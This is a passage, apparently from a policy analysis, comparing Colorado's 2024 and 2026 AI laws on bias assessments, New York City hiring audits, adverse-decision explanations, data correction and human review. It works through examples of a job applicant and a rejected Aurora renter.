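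The ratio contains no information about how many people the software scored, so the chain also needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. The software passed 24% of all applicants. If everyone really had a 24% chance, the two groups' rates would still differ a little from year to year, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

√(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.027

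The actual difference is 0.12, or about 4.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 100,000 times. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a 1977 case about teachers, the Supreme Court regarded differences of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect, and courts have since used that range as a rough guide.

The two measures can give different results. If the chain had scored only 50 people from each group and passed 15 and 9, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, which chance produces about one time in six. If a national employer scored 50,000 people from each group and passed 30% and 29%, its ratio of 0.97 would be well above the guideline, but the gap would be about 3.5 standard errors and almost certainly not due to chance.

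Neither measure can prove that the chain broke the law, because the chain may be able to justify the software. The totals can also mislead. Suppose the 1,000 people applied for two kinds of job:

| | White applicants | Latino applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Store jobs | 135 of 375 passed (36%) | 45 of 125 passed (36%) |
| Warehouse jobs | 15 of 125 passed (12%) | 45 of 375 passed (12%) |
| Total | 150 of 500 passed (30%) | 90 of 500 passed (18%) |

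The software passed both groups at the same rate within each kind of job. The gap in the totals exists only because most of the Latino applicants applied for the jobs that were harder to get. Equal totals can also hide a gap in one job. A useful review would therefore start with the totals and then break them down by job.

The 760 rejected people could not do any of this. Under the 2026 act, each of them can learn what role the software played in their own rejection and, on request, its name, its developer and the kinds of data it used. The act does not entitle them to the pass rates. Even if all 760 found one another and compared their notices, they would learn only that 350 were white and 410 were Latino. That 46% to 54% split looks unremarkable without knowing how many people in each group applied and passed.

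### Assessments under the Colorado Privacy Act

Some companies must still check for such gaps under an older law, the Colorado Privacy Act. The act regulates profiling, the use of automated processing to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their finances, health or reliability. Rule 9.06 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations* requires a company to complete a data protection assessment before it profiles people in a way that creates a foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact, financial injury or certain other harms.

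On paper, the data protection assessment that Rule 9.06 requires for profiling is stricter than the impact assessment Colorado dropped. The rule adds twelve items to what a data protection assessment must generally contain. They include the training data and logic behind the system, the advantages of automation over manual processing, and how the company evaluated the system for fairness and disparate impact, with the results. A company that bought the software must name the product and include copies of evaluations that show its accuracy and reliability. The company must also explain why the benefits outweigh the risks, which the 2024 act did not require. If the profiling is used in decisions about matters such as housing or insurance, the company must update the assessment every year with a new evaluation for disparate impact.

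The Colorado Department of Law also avoided a dispute over how the 2024 act defined algorithmic discrimination. Rule 9.06(D) ties "unlawful disparate impact" to violations of state or federal discrimination law, which is close to the wording business groups wanted.

These assessments are not public, but some of their contents may be. Rule 9.03 requires a company to state in its privacy notice whether it has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, and what it found. If a large landlord's software had passed 30% of white applicants and 18% of Latino applicants, a rejected applicant might be able to read about that gap in the notice. But the landlord could describe the result vaguely, and the rule does not require it to reveal trade secrets. Like the 2024 act, the rules set no threshold and do not require an outside auditor.

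The main weakness is who falls outside the Privacy Act:

- **Workers and job applicants.** The exclusion that leaves out the warehouse applicant also covers existing workers. The rules repeatedly mention decisions about "employment opportunities", but the exclusion leaves those words with little effect. California, by contrast, requires risk assessments under a privacy law that covers applicants.
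- **Financial institutions.** The Privacy Act exempts banks and other institutions that are subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial privacy, along with their affiliates.
- **Many public bodies.** State and local government data is generally exempt when the government uses it lawfully for noncommercial purposes, such as deciding who gets a benefit.
- **Smaller businesses.** The Privacy Act generally applies only to organizations that handle the data of at least 100,000 Colorado consumers a year, or 25,000 if they make money from selling personal data.

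A further exemption covers activities that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. Tenant-screening reports often fall under that law, so even a large landlord may not have to assess the screening it buys.

Under the 2024 act, a bank counted as compliant if its regulators' guidance was at least as strict as the state's requirements and required regular audits for discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the new law has no such exemption for federally regulated lenders. Banks will therefore have to give customers the new notices, but neither Colorado law will require them to assess their lending software. Federal law still forbids lending discrimination, and bank examiners may still ask about it.

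The repeal changes fairly little for a large company that must already assess its profiling of customers, because the company could probably have used one assessment for both the Privacy Act and the 2024 AI Act. The repeal has the largest effect on hiring, because the Privacy Act doesn't require an assessment there.

### New York City's bias audits

The best evidence on how such duties work comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software for hiring and promotion. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or how often it gives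 them a high score. The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result.

Early compliance looked very low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and an outsider can't tell an employer that has no covered tool from one that is ignoring the law.

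Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the ACLU, then looked for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. After hundreds of hours, they found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.80. This suggests that the audits found possible problems, but it is weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems, because many audits compared a lot of small groups and some low ratios would appear by chance. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall.

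A bigger problem is that many of the numbers poorly reflected how employers used the tools. Auditors of scoring tools counted how many people in each group scored above the median. The grocery chain's recruiter reads only the top 10% of applications, so a New York audit could show that men and women were equally likely to reach the top half without showing that he opens 14% of one group's applications and 6% of the other's. Auditors could also pool data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit.

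About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores usually show no bias, because they do not measure anything.

Another problem was that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose, for example, that another 100 people applied to the grocery chain and left the question about race blank. If all of them were Latino, the Latino pass rate would be 15% (90 of 600) if the software rejected them all and about 32% (190 of 600) if it passed them all. The ratio to the white rate of 30% could therefore be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.06.

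Using the same method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. That is a worst case, since people who leave a form blank rarely all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed these people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Colorado deployers would have faced the same problem. The 2024 act did not require them to collect data on race or sex, and federal rules generally bar lenders from asking about race except in mortgage lending. Some companies instead estimate race from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors.

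Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company Eticas.ai sells audits, describe similar weaknesses in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They drew on audits they had collected while building the company's compliance software. The difficulties they discuss include unreliable data, the choice of metrics and which demographic groups the audits cover.

Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency's first two years enforcing the law and called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached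 the agency. The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints.

### The paperwork objection

Lathrop GPM lists the impact assessments among the parts of the 2024 act that businesses criticized. Cost was one reason. A more basic objection is that companies will produce documents that satisfy the law without changing any decision. New York's experience supports this objection. If an employer can comply by publishing an audit of random numbers, the audit protects nobody and may do harm if the employer then advertises the tool as free of bias. One vendor wrote that its audit had made sure no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

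Colorado's assessment was open to the same abuse. A consultant could have sold hundreds of employers a nearly identical document that listed the seven subjects and reported no known risks. The rebuttable presumption would have given employers another reason to buy it.

Colorado's act differed from New York City's Local Law 144 in two important ways. A New York employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 without violating the law. In Colorado, an employer that found the same ratio would also have owed a duty of reasonable care, so its own assessment would have been evidence that it knew of the risk. Colorado's act also covered disability, age and other traits that New York's audits leave out, and it applied to housing, lending and health care as well as jobs.

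This link to liability gave companies a reason to stay vague, as with reports of discrimination to the attorney general. The annual review was supposed to prevent that, but it left too much to the employer's discretion. A short table showing the number of applicants and the pass rate by group for each job would have been harder to fudge than seven descriptive sections, and probably cheaper to produce.

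There is some evidence that outside scrutiny can change products. In 2019, Raji and Buolamwini retested commercial face-analysis software a year after *Gender Shades*, an audit that had named several companies. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the named companies had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, but a company not named in the first audit had not. The comparison involves only a handful of companies, so other explanations are possible, but it is consistent with the idea that companies fix faults sooner when their customers can read about them.

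That evidence supports a tougher requirement than the one Colorado dropped. *Gender Shades* was independent, public and specific, whereas a Colorado deployer could have assessed its own system, kept the result private and described it in general terms. Many assessments would probably have been formulaic. Some employers would still have compared their pass rates for the first time and found a disparity they could easily fix, as the grocery chain did with its deduction for employment gaps. Nobody knows how many would have done so, because Colorado replaced the act before enforcing it.

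## What people must be told about a decision

Under the 2024 act, a company could keep its impact assessment private but had to explain an adverse decision to the person it affected. Summaries of the 2026 act often suggest that Colorado dropped this duty along with the others. The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists "detailed consumer disclosures" among the things the new act omits, but later mentions disclosure about adverse outcomes.

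The legislature narrowed the duty to explain. Companies no longer have to give the principal reasons for a decision, and they can tell people much less before making it. They must still send a description within 30 days after an adverse outcome, and people can ask for some facts that the 2024 act did not cover, such as the name of the software.

### Notice before the decision

Suppose a woman applies to rent an apartment from a landlord whose software scores every applicant. Colorado's 2024 act required the landlord to notify her directly, in plain language, before deciding on her application. The notice had to describe the software, state its purpose and the nature of the decision, and give the landlord's contact details. It also had to tell her how to find the landlord's public statement about its systems and their risks. If she had a right under the Colorado Privacy Act to opt out of profiling,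 the notice had to mention that right. If the landlord could not reach her directly, it had to use another method reasonably likely to reach her.

The 2026 act requires a landlord only to state clearly that it uses covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in decisions that affect rental applicants, and to explain how to get more information. A prominent public notice is enough, such as a link beside the "Apply" button or a sign in the leasing office. The notice does not have to describe the software or mention the right to opt out, although that right remains in the Colorado Privacy Act.

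For someone who applies online, a link beside the submit button may work about as well as an email. A public notice works less well for people who never apply, such as workers whose employer uses software to choose whom to promote. Those passed over may not know they were considered. The act requires the notice to be "reasonably accessible at points of consumer interaction", but it is not obvious where that point is for a worker who is just doing her job.

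California requires a fuller notice under privacy rules that also take effect on 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. A business must state which categories of personal information affect the software's output, what part any human plays in the decision, and how it would decide about someone who opted out. But the rules apply only if the software makes the decision without real human involvement. A landlord whose staff properly review every score would not owe this notice in California, but might still owe a notice in Colorado.

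Patients in Colorado will often be told less than renters. Most health-care providers need only give a general notice that they use "advanced technologies", and can include it with their other paperwork on patients' rights. If covered ADMT helps decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance, the provider must describe the decision and the software's role, but can do so in a general disclosure issued in advance.

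### Two letters about one apartment

The landlord in Aurora declines anyone who scores below 600, and the landlord's staff do not look at those applications. The applicant scores 540, partly because the software has attached another woman's eviction judgment to her file. She has also paid her credit card late twice and has a short rental history.

Under the 2024 act, the landlord's letter might have read:

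> We have declined your application for Apartment 12. The principal reasons are an eviction judgment from March 2024 and two late credit card payments. Our screening software gave you a score of 540. We decline every application that scores below 600, so the score determined our decision. The software used court records and your credit history, which we obtained from a tenant-screening company, and the rental history you gave us. If any of this information is wrong, you can ask us to correct it. You can also appeal, and a member of our staff will review the decision.

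The applicant has never been evicted, so she would notice the mistake in the first paragraph.

The 2024 act did not expressly require the landlord to tell her the score or the cut-off. It did require a statement of "the degree to which, and manner in which" the system contributed to the decision, and the landlord could hardly have described that accurately without saying that the score decided the outcome. The act did not define a principal reason, and a landlord might have tried to give the low score itself as one, but that reading would have made the statement almost useless to her.

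Under the 2026 act alone, without any rules from the attorney general, the letter could read:

> We have declined your application for Apartment 12. We used screening software to score your application, and we decline applications that score below our minimum. The web page below has more information, including the name, version and developer of the software and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. You can ask us how to obtain your personal data and correct any errors in it. You can also ask for a person to review and reconsider our decision, to the extent commercially reasonable.

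She would not learn of the eviction judgment from this letter. The web page would mention court records, but the landlord could show the same page to every applicant. To find the mistake, she would have to suspect one, ask for her data and recognize the other woman's judgment in it.

The 2026 letter is better in two ways. The landlord has to send it within 30 days of the decision, whereas the 2024 act set no deadline. It also names the software and its developer, which could help a lawyer or reporter discover that one vendor had scored hundreds of rejected renters.

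The 2026 act also limits who gets a letter. The 2024 act covered any consequential decision that was "adverse to the consumer". Under the 2026 act, worse terms count as adverse only if they are materially worse than those offered to similar people and are reasonably likely to limit access or have a comparable effect. The landlord may not have to tell the applicant anything more if it accepts her but asks for an extra $100 deposit because of her score.

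### Four things that people call an explanation

Disagreements about the "right to an explanation" are often confusing because people use the phrase for several different kinds of information:

| What the applicant learns | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord used software | Yes, directly and before the decision | Yes, by public notice before the decision, then in the letter |
| What role the software played | Yes, including how much and in what way it contributed | Yes, in a plain-language description |
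| Why the landlord refused her | Yes, the principal reasons | No |
| How the model works | Only a general description of the system | No, only its name, version and developer on request |

Neither act entitled her to the model's formula or code. The main thing she loses is the reasons for the refusal. Without them, she could know everything else in the table and still not know that the landlord had confused her with someone else.

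At least when the landlord offers human review, the 2026 act requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the software's score of 540, without seeing source code or other trade secrets. The landlord must therefore make those factors available to its own reviewer but need not tell the applicant, although including them in the letter would then take little extra work.

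### How a score becomes a reason

Some scoring systems simply add and subtract points. Suppose a typical successful applicant for this apartment scores 690. The software then takes points off for whatever makes the new applicant look riskier:

| Information in her file | Effect on her score |
|---|---|
| Eviction judgment | −90 |
| Two late credit card payments | −40 |
| Short rental history | −20 |
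| Total | −150 |

Her score is 690 − 150 = 540. The eviction judgment is the main reason she was rejected, because without it her score would be 630 and the landlord would accept her. Removing only the late payments would give 580, and removing only the short rental history would give 560, neither of which is enough.

Reasons are harder to identify when a model lets one fact change the effect of another. Suppose a different model takes off 60 points for an eviction alone and 20 for late payments alone, but 120 for both together. If the vendor adds the eviction first, each fact accounts for 60 points. If it adds the late payments first, they account for 20 points and the eviction for 100. The Shapley value, a common solution, averages each fact's points over the possible orders. That gives (60 + 100) ÷ 2 = 80 points for the eviction and (60 + 20) ÷ 2 = 40 for the late payments.

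Another method could divide the 120 points differently. With hundreds of related inputs, two reasonable methods may even put different reasons first. This is a difficulty for vendors, but an applicant needs to know which facts in her file counted most against her, not the exact number of points.

When applicants compete, the outcome for each also depends on who else applied. If the grocery chain's recruiter opens only the 40 best-scoring applications, the chain could tell the person in 41st place what lowered her score, but it could not promise that fixing it would get her the job.

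Employers may also prefer not to give reasons because a court can treat a stated reason that proves false as evidence that the employer was hiding discrimination. That is also a good argument for requiring employers to explain more.

### What trade secrets cover

Both acts let a deployer withhold trade secrets and information that other laws protect. Under the 2024 act, a landlord that withheld information had to tell the applicant and give a basis for doing so. The 2026 act requires the landlord only to tell the applicant that it is withholding something.

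A trade secret is, roughly, valuable information that its owner takes steps to keep secret. The weights in a scoring model can easily qualify. A landlord's use of software usually would not, especially since the act requires a public notice of it. An eviction judgment in a public court file could not be the vendor's trade secret.

The score itself is a closer case. Crenshaw objects to a provision in the October draft rules that would give people their scores on request, because someone could use them to work out a model's logic. For a simple points system, this is possible. Suppose a score has a starting value and five factors:

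score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄ + b₅x₅

The x's are facts about the applicant, and the b's are the six numbers the vendor wants to keep secret. Six applicants with different enough files could pool their scores and data and solve for all the b's. A competitor could arrange that more easily than six strangers. Complicated models are much harder to copy this way, and a letter that lists two main reasons but no points reveals very little about any model.

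The 2026 act also leaves a gap when the developer, rather than the landlord, withholds information. A landlord has to provide only those details about the software and its data that it receives from the developer. The developer must tell the landlord if it withholds something, but the landlord must tell the applicant only about information that the landlord itself withholds. A landlord that never received the information could argue that it is not withholding anything. The applicant might then get an incomplete answer with no sign that anything is missing.

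### The reasons that federal law still requires

Federal law entitles some people to reasons regardless of Colorado law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to do this. It cannot just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low.

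Lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and they do so for very large numbers of automated decisions. This weakens the claim that explaining each refusal is impractical, although many lenders chose their scoring models with this duty in mind, unlike many sellers of hiring software.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a business relies on a consumer report, meaning a report on someone's credit, character or similar matters from a company that compiles such reports. If the Aurora landlord relied on one, it must name the reporting company and tell the applicant that she can dispute errors and has 60 days to ask for a free copy. It must also say that the reporting company did not make the decision and cannot explain it. If the landlord used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, but a rental score that lenders do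 not use may fall outside the law's definition of a credit score.

| Refusal | What federal law generally requires |
|---|---|
| A loan | The principal reasons, or an offer to provide them |
| An apartment, because of a consumer report | The reporting company's name and the rights to see and dispute the report, but no reasons |
| A job, because of a consumer report | A copy of the report before the refusal, then a similar notice, but no reasons |
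| A job or apartment, based only on the application | No explanation |

In the Aurora case, the free report would probably show the other woman's eviction judgment, so federal law might do more than the 2026 act to expose the mistake. If the landlord's own software had searched the court records, no reporting company would be involved, so the applicant would probably get no federal notice.

The 2026 act allows a lender to combine the federal and state notices in one letter if the letter satisfies both laws. The lender can add a brief statement that covered automated decision-making technology influenced the decision, and explain how the applicant can get more information and use their rights. People who apply for public benefits often have a separate right to reasons. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must give welfare recipients the reasons before it cuts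 off their payments, and some federal benefit programs have similar rules.

The loss of the 2024 requirement matters most for jobs, apartments and private school admissions, where often no other law requires a business to give a reason for refusing someone.

### Whether Rule 7 restores the reasons

The attorney general's rules may fill this gap. The details below come from the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which covers disclosures after an adverse outcome in Rule 6. The department has since revised it, and the interim draft of 6 October puts these disclosures in Rule 7.

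That draft would restore the duty to disclose the principal reasons and require more than the 2024 act did. A deployer would have to state the reasons "with specificity" and could not simply refer to its internal policies. If it relied on a score, it would have to disclose the person's score and identify the personal data behind it. It would have to disclose any inference that was a principal reason, such as a guess about a job applicant's social class from her address and work history. It would also have to say if a fact had led to an automatic denial or the application had failed because information was missing.

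Under the draft, a deployer that can contact someone in two ways, such as by email and by post, would generally have to send the letter both ways. It would also have to write the letter in a language it ordinarily uses with its customers, much as the 2024 act required.

Under the draft rules, a deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would be violating the act, even if it relied on a tool's output. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor could not supply the reasons behind an individual output. This could be the draft's biggest effect on the market, because vendors would have to build explanations into their products or lose customers.

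Still, the Aurora applicant might not learn about the eviction judgment, partly because the draft counts broad descriptions as specific enough. It accepts "health condition information" as a reason, and its example for a renter with a bad risk score mentions only "prior rental history and credit score". The landlord could tell the Aurora applicant the same thing. She knows her rental history is short, so she would have no particular reason to suspect that it now included someone else's eviction.

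The other problem is an exception for businesses that must send a notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Rule 6.7 of the August draft lets them add the instructions for requesting more information and the explanation of consumer rights to their federal notice, and omit the statement of reasons that Colorado otherwise requires. This makes sense for lenders, whose federal notice already contains reasons, but much less sense for landlords and employers that rely on consumer reports, because their federal notice contains none.

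In the draft's employment example, an employer uses software and consumer reports to pick 10 of 87 people to interview. The employer can send the other 77 a federal notice with the additions and never say why it rejected them. Landlords buy much of their screening from reporting companies, so the exception could cover much of the rental market.

The exception is also hard to reconcile with the 2026 act, which lets creditors rely on a federal notice only if that notice also meets the state requirements, including a description of the software's role. That provision does not mention landlords or employers. The attorney general could fix the problem by limiting the exception to federal notices that give reasons.

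Businesses could also challenge in court a rule requiring them to disclose the principal reasons for a decision, because the legislature removed that requirement and the attorney general would be restoring it. The act directs him to "clarify and implement" the disclosure requirements. It lists several things his rules may cover, such as data sources and the role of the software, but not reasons. The legislature did require an account of the principal factors for human reviewers, so it seems to have left reasons out of the list deliberately.

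The department's reading is defensible because the list of topics is not exhaustive and the legislature said it wanted people to receive "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions". A landlord also cannot say much about the role of a score without saying what the score reflected. Still, the 2024 text would have given the department's reading much firmer support.

Some commenters wanted more demanding rules. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on 24 October, asks for reasons specific to the decision, rather than just the categories of data involved. The Aurora applicant, for example, would be told about "an eviction judgment from March 2024" instead of "rental history". It was still uncertain in early December whether she would be entitled to either, because the rules were not final.

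### The dispute over naming data sources

Under the 2026 act, people who ask are entitled to learn the "types, categories, and sources" of the personal data used in the decision. The August draft would require a deployer to name each source. If a data broker had copied the eviction judgment from a court, the landlord would have to name both the broker and the court. The landlord would have to provide this immediately to someone who follows a link, or within ten business days to someone who asks by mail or email.

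The October draft keeps the requirement to name sources. According to Crenshaw, it also adds a presumption that a deployer knows where its vendors and their suppliers got their data. Crenshaw argues on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that deployers should be able to give categories of sources, such as "public records" or "consumer reporting agencies", or at most have to identify whoever supplied the data to them directly. He contends that large businesses may find it impossible to trace every item, and that doing so could expose trade secrets or help fraudsters.

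He also argues that the act would not ask for categories if businesses had to name every source. This is not very persuasive, because the categories in the act are categories of data, such as "court records", while a source would be a particular county court. Someone who knew one could still want to know the other.

The objection to the presumption is much stronger, because the act requires these details only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer". A landlord may not know where its vendor's supplier found a record, and a rule that presumes it does know seems to contradict that limit. The attorney general could instead require vendors to pass on what they know and hold the landlord responsible for asking.

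A compromise would be to require the names of sources for data behind the principal reasons, and only categories of sources for everything else. The landlord would have to trace one eviction judgment but not every entry in the applicant's credit history. The applicant would learn which broker and court to contact, which she could not learn from the category "public records."

### Telling people they are talking to AI

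The 2024 act also had a simpler disclosure duty, which applied even when no one was making a consequential decision. Under section 1704, a business that offered an AI system meant to interact with consumers had to make sure they knew it was AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person. If the Aurora landlord's website had an AI leasing assistant named Emma that answered questions about parking, the landlord would probably have had to tell visitors that Emma was AI.

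The 2026 act drops the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI, but House Bill 26-1263, which takes effect on the same day, imposes that duty on operators of conversational AI services. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must also estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and have procedures for responding to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. They may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to licensed professional services.

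The chatbot law may still leave out some systems that the 2024 act covered. Under the August draft rules, a system is not accessible to the general public if a company makes it available only to its own workforce. An employee who asks an internal chatbot about medical leave might therefore have no right under the new law to know that it is AI. The 2024 act would have protected her because it applied to any Colorado resident who interacted with such a system.

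A chatbot can also fall under both 2026 laws. If a landlord's chatbot, Emma, only answers questions, and the landlord neither intends nor allows anyone to use its answers in rental decisions, Emma is not covered ADMT. If Emma interviews and scores applicants, and the landlord uses the scores to choose tenants, the landlord must give notice before the decision and send a letter after a refusal. Telling applicants that Emma is AI would not satisfy either requirement, because they still would not know it was scoring them.

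## Correcting data and asking for human review

Suppose the Aurora applicant finds the other woman's eviction judgment in her file. Under either act, she can ask the landlord to correct the record and ask for a person to review the refusal. Under the 2026 act, correction is governed by the Colorado Privacy Act, which gives some people more rights than they had before and leaves others unsure what rights they have. A business can now refuse a human review because of its cost, but any review it does offer must meet a standard that the 2024 act didn't set.

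### How correction works

The 2024 act covered correction in a single clause. After an adverse decision, a deployer of any size had to let the person correct any incorrect personal data the system had processed in making the decision. The clause set no deadline and did not establish who would decide factual disputes. It also gave people no right to see their files, so a rental applicant, for example, would have had to spot a mistake from the landlord's stated reasons.

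Under section 1705 of the 2026 act, if she asks, the landlord must tell her how to request her personal data and correct anything "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". "Materially inaccurate" probably covers records that are literally true but misleading, such as an eviction case that a landlord filed and then dropped. The process must be consistent with section 6-1-1306, the part of the Privacy Act that lets people see and correct the data businesses hold about them.

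Read literally, the act requires the landlord only to give her instructions for requesting and correcting her data. The Colorado Attorney General reads it as giving people a right to do both. For correction, that reading is better, because another part of section 1705 refers to "the right to request correction".

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would give the landlord 45 days to answer a request. If the landlord got the disputed record from someone else and has no documents to support it, the applicant's word would be enough to settle the dispute. In this case the landlord may well have a copy of the eviction judgment, but the judgment would not prove that this applicant was the person evicted. Her date of birth might settle that.

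### Who can correct their data

The 2026 act extends the Privacy Act's right of correction to workers and job applicants, employment records, utilities' customer data and most state and local government data, all of which the Privacy Act otherwise excludes. The warehouse applicant can therefore correct a wrong date in her work history, and someone who lost a public benefit can correct the income figure the agency's software used.

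One of the three gaps the legislature left is that it lifted the exclusions for correcting data but not for seeing it, so the warehouse applicant may have a right to correct a record that the grocery chain does not have to show her. The August draft would fill this gap by letting anyone who receives an adverse outcome request the data behind it.

The act also does not mention the Privacy Act's size limits. A ten-person bakery could argue that those limits exempt it from correcting data, because the legislature listed the Privacy Act exclusions that do not apply and left the size limits off the list. The opposing reading is that section 1705 places its duties on every deployer and borrows only the procedure from the Privacy Act. The bakery's argument isn't frivolous, but the draft rules follow the opposing reading, which fits the rest of the 2026 act better.

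The Privacy Act still exempts banks and activities under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the eviction judgment came from a tenant-screening company, the applicant's most reliable way to correct it is to dispute it with that company under federal law. The company generally has 30 days to investigate. If it deletes the record, she can have it notify any landlord that received the report in the previous six months. Even then, federal law does not require the landlord to reconsider her application.

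### The score she cannot correct

Section 1705 does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The act does not define "protected evaluation". The landlord has to remove the eviction judgment from the applicant's file, but it does not have to treat her score of 540 as an error.

There is a reasonable case for this limit. Whether a court record belongs to her is a matter of fact, but a score is a judgment about how she will behave as a tenant. If applicants could correct their scores, everyone who was rejected could demand a higher one, and the landlord would have no fact to check the demand against.

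The 2024 act probably would not have let her correct the 540 either, because it covered data that the system "processed", and the score was the system's output. The two acts differ more when one company's score is an input to another's. Suppose the landlord's software uses a credit score that a lender's mistake has lowered. Under the 2024 act, she could have argued that the credit score was itself incorrect personal data. Under the 2026 act, she has to get the lender's mistake corrected and hope that a new credit score reaches the landlord.

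### Whether the landlord has to rescore her

Without the judgment, the applicant would have scored high enough for the landlord to accept her. But the right to correction covers only the record, as it did under the 2024 act. The landlord could fix the file, leave the refusal in place and still satisfy that part of the new act.

She has to rely instead on her separate right to "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the landlord owes her only to the extent commercially reasonable. The landlord would have trouble arguing that this costs too much, since running the software again takes seconds. A reviewer who knew that the judgment belonged to someone else and still relied on the 540 would also violate the act's rule against defaulting to the software's output.

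The August draft is more direct. It defines reconsideration after a correction as repeating the decision-making process with the correct data, and it requires the landlord to send her the result. She still has to ask for reconsideration, because the draft doesn't make a new score automatic after a correction.

Time is a bigger problem. The landlord has 30 days to send its letter. Under the August draft, it then has 45 days to give her the data and another 45 to correct it and complete a review, assuming she asks for both at once. If she replies to each message the same day and the landlord uses all its time, she gets an answer 120 days after the refusal, when someone else will probably be living in Apartment 12.

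The draft tries to deal with this by requiring deployers, "where possible", to suspend an adverse outcome while they correct data or conduct a review. That works for a tenant whose lease the landlord has declined to renew, or for a family about to lose a benefit. For a new applicant, it would mean holding an apartment empty. At a rent of $1,800 a month, 45 days of vacancy costs $2,700, and a landlord would surely argue that this is not practically possible. Neither the act nor the August draft requires the landlord to offer the applicant the next vacancy instead.

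In a comment on the October draft, published by Contestability, Thornhill also asks for protection against avoidable harm during a review. Thornhill separates correcting inaccurate data from questioning an institution's reliance on a score. The distinction matters to an applicant whose file is accurate but whose circumstances the software handles badly, such as a short rental history after years of caring for a parent. She has nothing to correct, so human review is her only remedy under the act.

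### Seeing the score and tracing the error

The department moved these rights to Rule 8 in its interim draft of 6 October. According to Crenshaw in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comments, Rule 8.3 treats a final score, rank, prediction or profile as personal data that a deployer must produce on request, and Rule 8.4 confirms that people cannot correct it. The Aurora applicant could therefore require the deployer to disclose the 540 but could not have it changed.

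Crenshaw wants deployers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. That would defeat the purpose of the right, because the applicant would learn that the landlord had used "court records", which she could already find out, but not which record was wrong. If the attorney general wants to protect models from copying, he could let deployers withhold some scores but require them to show people every fact used. The applicant would still lose something, because knowing that she fell 60 points short helps her judge whether one mistake could have made the difference.

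The October draft also covers data that the landlord does not hold. Within 15 days, the landlord would have to give the applicant a list of every third party that possesses or controls the relevant data, the categories of data each one holds, and instructions for exercising her rights with each. The list could help her more than the correction itself, because if the landlord fixes only its own copy, the data broker will send the same eviction judgment to the next landlord.

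Crenshaw objects to this tracing, as he does to naming every data source. He proposes that a deployer name only its direct supplier, within the 45 days allowed elsewhere in Rule 8. The longer deadline is hard to justify when the landlord can find that one name on an invoice. Requiring the deployer to name only its direct supplier within 15 days would be a fair compromise, provided the supplier then has to tell the applicant where it got the record.

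### When a business can refuse a review

The 2024 act required deployers to offer an appeal against an adverse decision and, "if technically feasible", to let a human review it. They did not have to offer an appeal when it would not be in the person's interest, such as when a delay could endanger her life. A person can almost always read a rental application, so technical feasibility would rarely have excused a landlord from offering human review. Even then, the landlord would still have owed the applicant some kind of appeal.

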